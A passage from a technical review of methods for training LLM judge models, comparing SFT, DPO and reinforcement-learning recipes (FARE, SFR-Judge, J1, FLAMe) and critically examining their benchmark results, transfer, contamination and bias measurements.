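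FARE also relies partly on a teacher. Developers of the Qwen models had said publicly that the finished Qwen3 models are difficult to fine-tune further. Xu and colleagues therefore built their smaller judge on the unfinished base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, and first trained it on a round of correct judgments written by the larger Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. After this "cold start", the judge began learning from its own judgments.

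### What FARE's ablations found

In an ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a recipe and keeps the rest, Xu and colleagues varied the share of verdict-only examples from 30% to 70%. Each score below is the average of the mean score on five pairwise benchmarks and the score on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in the steps of mathematical solutions.

| Verdict-only share | 8B model | 20B model |
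|---|---|---|
| 30% | 56.73 | 78.08 |
| 40% | 59.59 | 76.66 |
| 50% | 59.21 | 77.49 |
| 60% | 58.52 | 78.49 |
| 70% | 59.58 | 78.16 |

They chose 40% for the small model and 60% for the large one, but the scores show little clear pattern. For the small model, 40% beats 70% by a hundredth of a point, and for the large one, the two lowest scores come from shares in the middle of the range. They also chose the shares using the same benchmarks on which they report FARE's results, which probably inflates the final scores a little.

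The easy-to-hard ordering had a clearer effect. Compared with random order, it raised the small model's ProcessBench score from 53.4 to 58.0 but barely changed pairwise accuracy (61.5 with random order, 61.1 with easy-to-hard). Lucky guessing may explain the difference. A judge can guess right on an A-or-B question half the time, so four attempts are a poor measure of difficulty and sorting by them may not help much, whereas a judge that finds the wrong step four times in a row has very likely understood the solution.

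The large model started from gpt-oss-20B, an OpenAI model that normally writes out private reasoning before it answers. Xu and colleagues had included verdict-only examples to concentrate training on the verdict itself, which is harder if long reasoning comes first. Removing the reasoning from these examples raised the average from 74.7 to 76.2.

They also tested the finished judges with and without critiques, and the results count somewhat against the idea that a judge needs to reason before giving a verdict. The small model averaged 69.2 on pairwise tasks when it gave only a verdict and 66.0 when it also wrote a critique, while its ProcessBench score barely changed. Without critiques, the large model lost half a point on pairwise tasks but fell from 84.4 to 73.3 on ProcessBench. It also went without its private reasoning in that test, so the drop isn't due to the missing critique alone.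 A small judge may therefore choose between two answers as well or better when it gives only a verdict, while a larger one seems to need the intermediate text to locate a particular mistake.

### Learning from wrong judgments

FARE discards every judgment with the wrong verdict. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization* that discarding bad judgments wastes information, because SFT then shows a model only good judgments to imitate. Their SFR-Judge models learn from both good and bad judgments through direct preference optimization (DPO), which developers more often use to train chatbots on human preferences.

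DPO needs pairs of outputs for the same input, one preferred (y⁺) and one rejected (y⁻). It also needs a frozen copy of the model from before training, called the reference. *FairJudge* (2026) applies the standard formula to judgments:

p = sigmoid(β × [log π(y⁺) − log π(y⁻) − log π_ref(y⁺) + log π_ref(y⁻)])

Training minimizes −log p. At the start, the model and the reference are identical, so the bracket is zero, p is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training then raises the log-probability of the right judgment by 4 and lowers that of the wrong one by 6, the bracket becomes 10. With β at 0.1, a common setting, p is sigmoid(1), or 0.73, and the loss drops to 0.31.

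The subtraction in DPO is useful because a right and a wrong critique of the same two answers may share most of their wording. SFT on the right critique also makes the shared sentences more likely in the wrong one. In DPO, if two judgments differ only in the final verdict letter, the terms for the shared text cancel and the training signal comes entirely from that letter.

To build their pairs, Wang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct write twenty judgments per prompt and sorted them by whether the verdict matched the existing label. The critiques in a pair differ in wording as well as verdict. Since the verdict may be one word in a 200-word critique, the team worried that the judge would learn mostly from the other 199. They therefore removed the critiques from 15% of their 680,000 pairs, leaving only the verdicts, and found that these pairs helped even when the judge later wrote critiques.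 FARE includes verdict-only examples for the same reason.

In a further 15% of the pairs, the judge receives a correct evaluation and has to reconstruct the response it describes. The original response is the preferred output, and a smaller Llama model's attempt is the rejected one. The remaining 70% are pairs of full critiques.

Wang and colleagues also added an SFT term to the DPO loss to keep the right judgment probable. DPO only rewards a wider gap between the right and wrong judgments, so both can become less likely as long as the wrong one falls faster. *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025) describes a similar two-stage recipe of SFT followed by DPO on the model's own right and wrong judgments, plus a small SFT term to prevent over-optimization. The DPO stage concentrates on questions that GPT-4o had failed to judge correctly and consistently.

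DPO also can't use a hard sample if every attempt is wrong, because it needs a correct judgment to pair with an incorrect one. *Judging the Justification* (2026) discards these samples, as FARE does. *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (2024) keeps them in training. If all of a model's judgments favor the same answer, the method prompts it again, once with a correct hint and once with an incorrect one, and pairs the two resulting judgments. However, a critique written to fit a hint may be a rationalization that the judge could not have produced by itself.

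### Reinforcement learning on the verdict

In reinforcement learning, the judge writes judgments throughout training and receives a reward for each. This doesn't require example critiques, because a program can compare the judge's final verdict with the label. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained judges of 8 and 70 billion parameters this way, giving a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for an incorrect one.

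The training data consisted of only 22,000 pairs of responses, none with human preference labels. For 17,000 real user prompts, a language model altered the request and answered the altered version, and that answer became the worse response. The other 5,000 pairs came from mathematics problems, where the worse response had a wrong final answer. The reward on the pairs built from user prompts is therefore reliable only to the extent that answers to altered requests are in fact worse.

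The training algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each input the judge writes a group of judgments, and GRPO compares each reward R_i with the others in the group:

A_i = (R_i − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

Training makes a judgment more likely if its advantage, A_i, is positive and less likely if it is negative. If the judge writes eight judgments and two are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right judgment gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If six were right, the advantages would be +0.58 and −1.73. A right judgment therefore counts for more when fewer of the eight are right, whereas FARE gives every kept judgment the same weight. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that input. GRPO also limits how far one update can move the model.

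Pairwise judges can still change their verdict when the two responses swap places. Whitehouse and colleagues tried rewarding the judge only when it was right in both orders. For the 8-billion-parameter judge, this raised consistent accuracy on JudgeBench from 42.0% to 45.4%. On a larger set of problems with known answers, consistent accuracy rose from 39.1% to 43.9% while accuracy in a single order slipped from 59.2% to 58.4%, so the gain there came from more consistent verdicts.

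Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *J4R*, changed the algorithm for the same purpose. They put judgments from both response orders into one group and add two advantages, one calculated over the whole group and one within each order. Suppose a judge is right four times out of four when the better response comes first, but only once out of four when it comes second. A right verdict in the easy order gets a combined advantage of about +0.8, while the single right verdict in the hard order gets about +2.5, so most of the learning happens in the order where the judge is weak.

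A judge that scores each response separately can't have this problem. Whitehouse and colleagues trained one on the same pairs, with a reward of 1 if the better response got the higher score. At 8 billion parameters it reached 57.7% on JudgeBench, compared with 45.4% for the pairwise judge with the consistency reward. This gap overstates the difference, because a judge has to be right in both orders, and separate scores don't change with the order. Guessing therefore gets close to 50% with separate scores but only 25% with pairwise verdicts. The judge with separate scores was right on about 63% of pairs when the 8% it scored as ties are left out, and the pairwise judge was right on about 61% when the 26% on which its verdict changed with the order are left out.

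RM-R1 is another family of pairwise judges trained with GRPO, starting from Qwen models that had already learned reasoning from DeepSeek's outputs. The judges are trained to write their own reference answer and compare the responses with it. J1's judges learned to do something similar during training, and Whitehouse and colleagues partly credit it for their success. The FARE team deliberately avoided having the judge write a reference, arguing that a wrong one can badly mislead the judge and that solving a problem is usually harder than checking someone else's solution.

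### Costs, and which comparisons are fair

The recipes differ greatly in how much text a model has to generate for training.

| Judge | Method | Training data | Judgments generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAMe | SFT on labels | At most 960,000 examples, from a pool of 5.3 million | None |
| FARE | Rejection-sampling SFT | 2.5 million samples | Four per sample, by the judge |
| SFR-Judge | DPO with an SFT term | 680,000 pairs | Twenty per prompt, by a 70B teacher |
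| J1 | Reinforcement learning | 22,000 pairs, in both orders | A group per input, by the judge, throughout training |

Xu and colleagues rejected reinforcement learning for FARE because it takes too much time and computing power to run on millions of samples. They note that earlier attempts to scale it up used a model of only 1.5 billion parameters and needed improvised fixes. Wang and colleagues describe DPO as a stable and efficient compromise between SFT and reinforcement learning. *Judging the Justification* uses only four ordinary data-center GPUs for both SFT and DPO, because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

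A fair test of which method makes the better judge would keep the data and the starting model fixed. The closest comparison is between J1 and EvalPlanner, an earlier judge from an overlapping team at Meta. Both used the same 22,000 pairs, but EvalPlanner was trained on them with SFT and DPO. In the table, PPE is a large benchmark that combines human votes on chatbot answers with problems that have known solutions, and the JudgeBench figures are consistent accuracy.

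| Model | RewardBench | PPE | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no judge training | 69.5 | 55.5 | 32.3 |
| EvalPlanner 8B (DPO) | 83.0 | 54.1 | 30.2 |
| J1 8B (reinforcement learning) | 85.7 | 59.8 | 42.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, no judge training | 85.4 | 65.8 | 48.6 |
| EvalPlanner 70B (DPO) | 93.8 | 67.9 | 56.6 |
| J1 70B (reinforcement learning) | 93.3 | 69.6 | 60.0 |

At 8 billion parameters, reinforcement learning is clearly ahead. J1, which was trained that way, improved on the untrained Llama model on all three tests, while EvalPlanner gained 13.5 points on RewardBench but scored slightly below the untrained model on the other two. At 70 billion, the gap is small, and EvalPlanner scores higher on RewardBench. J1 leads by 3.4 points on JudgeBench, which is only about twelve of the test's 350 pairs.

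The difference in prompts probably isn't the explanation. EvalPlanner, unlike J1, writes a plan before evaluating, but when Whitehouse and colleagues trained J1 with a plan-first prompt, its scores hardly changed on RewardBench and rose by two points on JudgeBench.

Most other comparisons change several things at once. Whitehouse and colleagues credit the quality of their data for J1's win over DeepSeek-GRM, a judge trained on over a million examples, but J1 has 70 billion parameters and DeepSeek-GRM has only 27 billion. SFR-Judge differs from FLAMe in its data and starting models as well as in using DPO. Wang and colleagues also report that SFT alone worked less well in their own setup, which is better evidence for DPO than the comparison with FLAMe. Atla, a company that trains judges, still calls the choice of method an open research question in *Selecting a training objective for an AI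 evaluator*.

FARE's lead over J1 on JudgeBench shows how much the starting model can matter. At 8 billion parameters, FARE scores 55.7 and J1 scores 42.0, but FARE's starting model scored 48.3 after its cold start and J1's scored 32.3. Training added 7.4 points for FARE and 9.7 for J1, so FARE's lead does not show that 2.5 million samples and simple SFT are better than 22,000 pairs and reinforcement learning.

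## Does the training carry over to rating tasks the model never saw?

Vu and colleagues tested FLAMe on 12 benchmarks containing 53 rating tasks. They kept all the benchmarks out of training except HelpSteer, which therefore only tests FLAMe on new examples of a task it was trained on. The 53 tasks are also less varied than they may seem, because RewardBench combines 23 datasets and LLM-AggreFact combines ten, and FLAMe gets the same instructions for every dataset within each of these benchmarks.

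The team put every task into FLAMe's three-block format. They ran RewardBench in full. For every other task, they randomly sampled 256 items, or used every item if there were fewer, to limit the cost of querying commercial models.

The best measure of transfer is the gap between FLAMe and its starting model, the instruction-tuned PaLM-2-24B, because the two differ only in FLAMe's training on the pooled human judgments. A comparison with a model like GPT-4 would also reflect differences in size, design and original training data.

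| Benchmark | Question for the judge | Starting model | FLAMe-24B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummFeedback | What grade does this summary deserve? | 13.3 | 48.0 | +34.7 |
| HelpSteer (in training) | How helpful, correct, coherent, complex or verbose is this response? | 20.0 | 48.4 | +28.4 |
| LLM-AggreFact | Does the document fully support this claim? | 54.8 | 81.1 | +26.3 |
| ContrSearch | Which continuation of a text is better? | 46.0 | 69.9 | +23.9 |
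| RewardBench | Which response is better? (chat, safety, reasoning) | 62.9 | 86.0 | +23.1 |
| AlpacaFarm | Which response to an instruction do people prefer? | 52.3 | 58.2 | +5.9 |
| HHH | Which response is more helpful, honest or harmless? | 85.5 | 91.4 | +5.9 |
| LitTrans | Which translation of a literary passage is better? | 62.5 | 67.2 | +4.7 |
| RankGen | Which continuation of a passage do people prefer? | 58.2 | 62.1 | +3.9 |
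| LFQAEval | Which long answer to a question is better? | 70.3 | 74.2 | +3.9 |
| Dipper | How good is this paraphrase? | 48.3 | 48.3 | 0.0 |
| CoPoet | Which piece of poetry is better? | 54.2 | 53.6 | −0.6 |

Scores rose on nine of the 11 held-out benchmarks, stayed the same on one and fell on one. The average gain is 12 points, but the median is only 5.9, because four benchmarks gained more than 20 points and the other seven gained less than 6.

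### Which gains are larger than the sampling error?

A score from 256 items is only an estimate of how the judge would do on all such items. If the true accuracy is p and the sample has n items, the usual 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For an accuracy near 50% on 256 items, the margin of error is about 6 points either way. Some of the sets are smaller. Vu and colleagues don't list their sizes, but these can be estimated from the scores, because each score is a whole number of correct answers divided by the number of items. The ContrSearch scores of all ten models in the comparison fit a set of 113 items, which gives a margin of about 9 points. CoPoet's scores fit 153 items and Dipper's fit 180, with margins of about 8 and 7 points. HHH has 221 items, according to Lambert and colleagues.

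The uncertainty of a gain also depends on how often the two models disagree, assuming they judged the same sample. On AlpacaFarm, the starting model got 134 of 256 items right and FLAMe got 149, but the published scores don't show how often they disagreed. If FLAMe corrected 20 of the starting model's mistakes and made 5 new ones, the difference of 15 would be good evidence of improvement. If it corrected 60 and made 45 new ones, the same difference could easily be chance.

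This problem doesn't affect the four large gains. On ContrSearch, the smallest set of the four, FLAMe got 79 items right and the starting model got 52. That difference would be hard to explain by chance even if the two models shared no mistakes. The gain on HHH, from 189 correct to 202, is probably real too. FLAMe made 19 mistakes there, and if the starting model also made about half of them, the gain of 5.9 points has a margin of error of about 5 points.

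The gains on AlpacaFarm, LitTrans, RankGen and LFQAEval are too small to trust individually. But across all seven benchmarks with small changes, including the two that didn't improve, FLAMe has 59 more correct answers on 1,578 items, a gain of 3.7 points. Chance would rarely produce this, even if the two models differed in correctness on 40% of the items. So the training seems to help a little on tasks like these, though it's unclear on which ones.

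Sampling error also doesn't account for variation between training runs, which may have affected the ContrSearch result. Vu and colleagues made FLAMe-RM by training FLAMe for just 50 more steps on other comparisons, and it scored 57.5 on ContrSearch, with 14 fewer correct answers than FLAMe. RankGen's task is nearly the same as ContrSearch's, yet FLAMe gained only 3.9 points there. If FLAMe had learned a general skill at judging continuations, its gains on the two benchmarks should have been similar, and 50 more steps shouldn't have removed half of the ContrSearch gain.

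### How new were the tasks?

Most of FLAMe's large gains are on tasks that closely resemble its training data. SummFeedback is the clearest case. Vu and colleagues say they trained on comparisons of summaries and saved the grades from the same dataset for this test, but their list of training data includes both formats, and they don't explain the discrepancy. If the grades were held out, the result shows that a model can apply what it learned from comparing summaries to grading them, but not that it can judge an unfamiliar kind of text or agree with an unfamiliar team of raters.

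The two largest benchmarks have parts that moved very differently:

| Part of the benchmark | Starting model | FLAMe-24B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench: Chat | 89.9 | 94.7 | +4.8 |
| RewardBench: Chat Hard | 61.2 | 66.2 | +5.0 |
| RewardBench: Safety | 55.3 | 88.5 | +33.2 |
| RewardBench: Reasoning | 45.2 | 94.7 | +49.5 |
| LLM-AggreFact: claims in model responses | 34.4 | 82.3 | +47.9 |
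| LLM-AggreFact: Wikipedia claims | 28.9 | 77.7 | +48.8 |
| LLM-AggreFact: summaries | 68.2 | 85.3 | +17.1 |
| LLM-AggreFact: long-form answers | 71.7 | 72.7 | +1.0 |

About nine-tenths of the RewardBench gain comes from Safety and Reasoning. FLAMe was trained on safety comparisons from HH RLHF and BeaverTails, which aren't in RewardBench but cover the same kind of judgment. The overlap in Reasoning is closer. Lambert and colleagues built their 447 mathematics pairs from PRM800K, matching a reference answer with a model's incorrect answer. Vu and colleagues also built training pairs from PRM800K, some of them by matching a human solution with a model's incorrect one, and they trained FLAMe to generate PRM800K's correct solutions.

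The 984 code pairs come from HumanEvalPack, which was published in the same paper as CommitPack, one of FLAMe's training sources. Both tasks require the judge to tell correct code from buggy code, and HumanEvalPack covers the same six programming languages that Vu and colleagues list for their own data.

Vu and colleagues dropped RewardBench's Prior Sets because of overlap with FLAMe's training data, but they kept the mathematics pairs, which make up half of the Reasoning score. They don't report checking whether any of those math problems also appear in the training data.

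Training and test pairs from the same source can share quirks that a model learns to exploit, even if they have no problems in common. Vu and colleagues found that the correct answer is the longer one in only 6.5% of RewardBench's mathematics pairs, so a judge that always picked the shorter answer would be right about 93% of the time. If the training pairs from PRM800K are similarly lopsided, FLAMe could have learned to pick the shorter answer instead of checking the mathematics. Length can't explain its results on code, though, where picking the shorter program would score only about 64%. FLAMe's Reasoning score of 94.7 means that it got at least 89% of the code pairs right, even if it got every mathematics pair right.

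Some of the summaries in LLM-AggreFact, on which FLAMe was tested, may also appear in FLAMe's training data, but Vu and colleagues don't say whether they checked. *MiniCheck* (2024) built LLM-AggreFact by merging datasets from recent work on checking claims against documents. One is AggreFact, from *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (2022), which draws on CNN news stories and XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. FLAMe's training data includes human annotations of XSum summaries, as well as FRANK, QAGS and SummEval, three other sets of summary ratings. The 2022 study also used the FRANK and QAGS papers in its survey of error types.

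Any such overlap could explain only part of the gain, because summaries account for four of the ten datasets and about a quarter of the improvement. Most of the rest comes from datasets of claims in model responses and on Wikipedia, none of which is in FLAMe's training list. But FLAMe had already trained on more than a dozen datasets about whether one text supports another, which is also what LLM-AggreFact tests. The results are therefore good evidence of transfer to new datasets, but not to a new kind of task.

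The best candidates for a new kind of task are the poems and literary translations, since no source in the pool is devoted to either. Scores fell 0.6 points on the poems and rose 4.7 points on the literary translations. In their July 2024 preprint, Vu and colleagues state that none of the tasks in these and seven other smaller benchmarks were in the training data. The conference version omits that sentence without explanation.

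The low scores on CoPoet and Dipper are weak evidence that transfer fails on unfamiliar material, because every model did about equally badly on each. All ten models scored between 49.0 and 57.5 on CoPoet, so its labels may mostly reflect individual taste, which no judge can predict. The same may be true of Dipper, where scores ranged from 42.2 to 50.6 even though FLAMe's pool contains several paraphrase datasets.

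### How much of the gain is learning how to answer?

A judge's ratings can improve without the judge getting better at recognizing quality. It may have learned to format its answer correctly, to stop giving the same answer every time, or to use the grading scale as a group of raters did. Developers would still want these improvements, but a short example in the prompt might provide some of them without training.

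Learning the required answer format explains little of the gain on RewardBench. The starting model scored 89.9 on Chat, so it must already have been able to read two responses and return a usable choice. It scored close to chance on Safety and Reasoning, where the instructions were the same. Long programs might have hurt its performance in some other way.

On LLM-AggreFact, by contrast, the starting model scored 28.9 on the Wikipedia claims, far below the 50 expected from guessing at random between the two possible answers. It may have nearly always answered that the document supported the claim. That would fit its scores on all four parts, since it would do well where most claims are supported and badly where few are. This is a guess, because Vu and colleagues don't publish the model's answers.

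Much of FLAMe's gain may have come from correcting a systematic error in the starting model's answers. The Wikipedia scores are consistent with a set of 197 items, of which the starting model got 57 right. Reversing each of its answers would make 140 correct, or 71.1%, without any skill at checking facts. FLAMe's 77.7% is only 6.6 points higher. On claims in model responses, reversing the answers would give 65.6%, well below FLAMe's 82.3%. FLAMe did learn something about checking claims, but much less than its 48-point gain on the Wikipedia items suggests.

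Scores on SummFeedback and HelpSteer may partly reflect how a judge uses the scale. On SummFeedback, the starting model matched the human grade for only 13.3% of the summaries. A judge could rank all the summaries perfectly and still score this low if it gave 6 whenever the raters gave 5. Among models that hadn't trained on this pool, scores ranged from 15.6% for GPT-3.5-turbo to 50.8% for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, with GPT-4o at 30.9%. These differences don't match the models' general ability, so they probably depend in part on where each model places its grades. A large part of FLAMe's 34.7-point gain may therefore come from adjusting to the raters' scale. Reporting how well each judge ranked the summaries, alongside exact matches, would have separated this adjustment from better ranking.

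Another useful control would be to give the starting model a few solved examples from each benchmark before testing it. If its score on the Wikipedia claims then rose to 70, most of that gain wouldn't require training on 5.3 million judgments. Vu and colleagues compared the models without such examples, and they don't report how often the starting model's output was unusable.

### The missing experiments

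The starting-model comparison measures the effect of training on the whole pool. It doesn't test whether the variety of tasks produced that effect, as the main claim for a general-purpose autorater holds. Training on the factuality tasks alone might have produced the same score on LLM-AggreFact. *MiniCheck* gives some reason to think so, because its model reached GPT-4's accuracy on the benchmark with only 770 million parameters and training only in fact-checking, on factual errors that GPT-4 had helped to create.

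A direct test would train models on, say, 10, 25, 50 and 102 tasks, with the same number of examples each time, and plot the held-out score against the number of tasks. Wei and colleagues did this with FLAN, and their method of leaving out a whole cluster of tasks would also suit a pool of human judgments. For example, a team could train on everything except the factuality tasks and then test on LLM-AggreFact. A gain there would be much better evidence that judging is a general skill.

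FLAMe also comes in only one size, and Vu and colleagues left both model size and data size out of their analysis. But model size can determine whether training helps or hurts on unseen tasks. Instruction tuning made FLAN's smaller models worse at them. A developer who wants a judge with only 2 billion parameters can't tell from FLAMe whether the method would work.

The later judge families only partly fill this gap. FARE comes in two sizes, but they started from different companies' models, so the effect of size can't be separated from their other differences. J1's training raised JudgeBench scores about as much at 70 billion parameters as at 8 billion, which suggests that judge training can help at both sizes. However, J1 didn't learn from a large pool of rating tasks.

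### Why some comparisons transfer better than others

Even a complete curve would not show which tasks to add. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) give a mathematical account of when training comparisons prepare a Bradley-Terry reward model for test comparisons. In their account, success depends on two quantities, margin and connectivity.

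The margin is the difference between the scores of two responses, y and y′, to the same prompt, x:

Δ_r = r(x, y) − r(x, y′)

Pairs of responses are easier to rank correctly when their true scores are far apart. The model ranks a pair correctly if its estimate of the difference between the two scores has the right sign, which is guaranteed when the error in that estimate is smaller than the true difference. Suppose the true difference is 2 and the estimate is off by 1.5. The estimate is then at least 0.5, so the model still ranks the better response higher. If the true difference were 1, the same error could bring the estimate down to −0.5 and reverse the ranking.

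Connectivity determines how large the errors are likely to be. If the members of two chess clubs play only within their own club, thousands of games will rank the players in each club very precisely, but they can't show whether the best player in one club would beat the best player in the other. A few games between the clubs would improve that comparison more than thousands of extra games within them.

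Something similar can happen with text. Two scoring functions might agree on everything except the value of rhyme. If no training pair contains a difference in rhyme, both functions fit the training data equally well, and the model may learn either one. They will disagree as soon as the test includes poems. Pukdee and colleagues define connectivity by looking for the worst case of this kind:

λ = the minimum over f and g of [average of (Δ_f − Δ_g)² on training comparisons] / [variance of f − g on test responses]

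Here f and g are any two scoring functions the model could learn. The denominator measures how much they differ on the test responses, and the numerator measures how much of that difference the training comparisons reveal. If λ is close to zero, two functions can look almost the same in training but behave differently in the test.

The two quantities come together in a lower limit on test accuracy, which holds with high probability and for any threshold k above zero:

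accuracy ≥ Pr(|Δ_r*| ≥ k) − C / (k²λ)

The first term is the share of test pairs with a true margin of at least k. The second is a penalty for estimation error. C is larger for more flexible models and smaller when there is more training data.

In an invented example, 80% of test pairs have a margin of at least 1, 60% have a margin of at least 2, and C/λ is 0.1. Setting k to 1 then guarantees an accuracy of at least 70%. If connectivity falls to a quarter, C/λ rises to 0.4 and the guarantee at k = 1 drops to 40%. Setting k to 2 now gives a better guarantee, but it is only 50%, the same as guessing. The model may still do better than guessing, but the training data no longer guarantees it.

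Pukdee and colleagues first tested the theory on artificial data with known true scores. Spreading the scores apart without changing their order made them easier to learn, especially from small samples. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy. Connectivity was lowest when the rejected responses were either much too easy or much too hard to tell from the chosen ones. Choosing comparisons to raise connectivity helped only if the margins were already large enough.

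They then tried four real preference datasets. They took 10,000 pairs from each and used them to train a linear scoring layer on top of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. They tested all four scorers on the same pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instruction-following. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity to the test (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
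|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP, the collection of Reddit votes, has the smallest margins, but a model trained on it did better on UltraFeedback than one trained on HH-RLHF or PKU-SafeRLHF. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to SHP's higher connectivity, since the other two datasets focus on safety and UltraFeedback covers a broad range of requests. Training on UltraFeedback itself worked best even though its connectivity is lower than SHP's, and they attribute that result to its larger margins.

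This is suggestive, but four datasets are very few for testing a two-variable explanation, because almost any ranking can be made to fit. The theory also does little to explain the first two rows, where connectivity differs almost fourfold but accuracy is about the same. The test labels came from another reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, so accuracy here measures agreement with that model, not with people.

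This account may not fully apply to FLAMe, which has no score r and whose instructions let it use different criteria for different tasks. The account also assumes that the data fit the Bradley-Terry model. Pukdee and colleagues warn that they may not fit when someone produces the better response by editing the worse one, as programmers do when they fix a bug.

Still, the idea of connectivity matches the pattern in FLAMe's results fairly well. Accuracy on Reasoning more than doubled, and the pool has many comparisons between correct and faulty solutions, while accuracy on CoPoet didn't change, and few comparisons in the pool depend on the qualities of a poem. A team could test the idea by adding tasks to a pool one at a time. If the idea is right, even a large tenth dataset of chatbot preferences should help little on a new rating task if its responses differ in the same ways as those in the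 first nine. A small dataset should help more if its pairs differ in a way that matters for the new task and is missing from the rest of the pool.

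## Trained autoraters against proprietary judge models

Training on the judgment pool improved FLAMe's starting model, but a developer who needs a judge could instead prompt a strong commercial model. Vu and colleagues compared FLAMe with four such models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. They report that FLAMe beat all four on 8 of 12 benchmarks.

### What the eight wins consist of

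"FLAMe" in this claim refers to three models: FLAMe-24B, the general-purpose judge, and FLAMe-RM and FLAMe-Opt-RM, two versions adapted to RewardBench. For each benchmark, the count uses the highest score among the three.

| Benchmark | Best proprietary judge | FLAMe-24B | Best FLAMe model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 85.9 (GPT-4) | 86.0 | 87.8 |
| LLM-AggreFact | 80.6 (GPT-4) | 81.1 | 81.1 |
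| SummFeedback | 46.5 (GPT-4) | 48.0 | 53.1 |
| AlpacaFarm | 55.5 (GPT-3.5-turbo) | 58.2 | 58.2 |
| ContrSearch | 57.5 (GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo) | 69.9 | 69.9 |
| HelpSteer (in training) | 41.3 (Claude 3 Opus) | 48.4 | 48.4 |
| RankGen | 66.0 (GPT-4o) | 62.1 | 69.5 |
| CoPoet | 56.9 (GPT-4) | 53.6 | 57.5 |
| HHH | 94.6 (GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus) | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| LitTrans | 72.7 (GPT-4o) | 67.2 | 69.5 |
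| LFQAEval | 77.0 (GPT-4) | 74.2 | 74.2 |
| Dipper | 50.6 (Claude 3 Opus) | 48.3 | 48.3 |

The FLAMe models together lead on eight benchmarks, but no single model leads on more than six. FLAMe-24B leads on six, including HelpSteer, which it was trained on. FLAMe-RM also leads on six, and FLAMe-Opt-RM on three. The total reaches eight because FLAMe-Opt-RM beat GPT-4o on RankGen and FLAMe-RM beat GPT-4 on CoPoet, two wins that a developer running only one judge would not get together.

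The proprietary column is generous in the same way, since it takes the best of four models. In direct comparisons, FLAMe-24B beats Claude 3 Opus on nine benchmarks, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o on seven each. FLAMe-24B averages 67.3 on the 11 held-out benchmarks, compared with 65.6 for GPT-4. But most of that lead comes from ContrSearch, where FLAMe lost half of its gain after 50 more training steps. Without ContrSearch, the averages are 67.0 and 66.6.

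Many of the individual wins are tiny. FLAMe-RM's lead on CoPoet is one pair of poems out of about 153, and FLAMe-24B's lead on SummFeedback is four summaries out of 256. On LLM-AggreFact, FLAMe-24B is ahead by 0.5 points, but the margin of error is at least 1.5 points because Vu and colleagues sampled no more than 256 items from each of the ten datasets. On AlpacaFarm, the best proprietary judge was GPT-3.5-turbo, the weakest of the four overall. The other three scored about 50, the score expected from guessing, so a win there is poor evidence that an autorater has caught up with GPT-4.

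The proprietary models' wins are no more certain. They led by seven answers each on HHH and LFQAEval, eight on LitTrans and four on Dipper. Vu and colleagues suggest that the companies may have optimized their models for the abilities tested in the first three, but they offer no evidence. Larger models may simply know more about literature and foreign languages.

FLAMe-24B led GPT-4 by 0.1 points on RewardBench overall, but the two models differed much more in two categories. GPT-4 scored higher on Chat Hard (74.3 to 66.2), while FLAMe-24B scored higher on Reasoning (94.7 to 86.9). Reasoning is also the category where FLAMe's training data shares some sources with the test pairs.

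Another proprietary model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 88.1 on the public RewardBench leaderboard, above FLAMe-RM's 87.8. Vu and colleagues list this score but leave Gemini out of their count of wins, which would otherwise fall from eight to seven. They also make a narrower, more accurate claim that in July 2024 FLAMe-RM had the highest RewardBench score of any generative model trained only on permissively licensed data.

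The prompts may also have favored FLAMe. Vu and colleagues gave the proprietary judges the same instructions as FLAMe, which had been trained on that format. A developer using GPT-4 would normally adjust the prompt, which can affect accuracy. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) found in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* that GPT-4's accuracy on one set of comparisons rose from 75.8% to 77.1% when it explained its reasoning before giving a verdict. That gain is larger than FLAMe-24B's lead on RewardBench or LLM-AggreFact.

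Overall, FLAMe-24B was about as good a judge as the early-2024 version of GPT-4. This is impressive for a 24-billion-parameter model trained on public ratings.

### The CoBBLEr bias test

Vu and colleagues also report that FLAMe is less biased than GPT-4 on CoBBLEr, a 2023 benchmark that measures six kinds of bias.

| Bias | What would reveal it | Guessing | GPT-4 | FLAMe-24B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
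| Order | The judge favors a response because of its position | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Compassion | The verdict changes when the prompt gives the real names of the models that wrote the responses | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| Length | The judge favors longer or shorter responses | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Egocentric | The judge favors its own responses | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Bandwagon | The judge follows a statement that 90% of people prefer one response | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
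| Attention | An irrelevant remark, such as "Response A is about cats," affects the verdict | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Average | | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.13 |

Vu and colleagues summarize these results by saying that FLAMe did about as well as GPT-4 or better on all six biases. The bandwagon scores contradict this, because GPT-4 never followed the supposed majority and FLAMe-24B did so fairly often.

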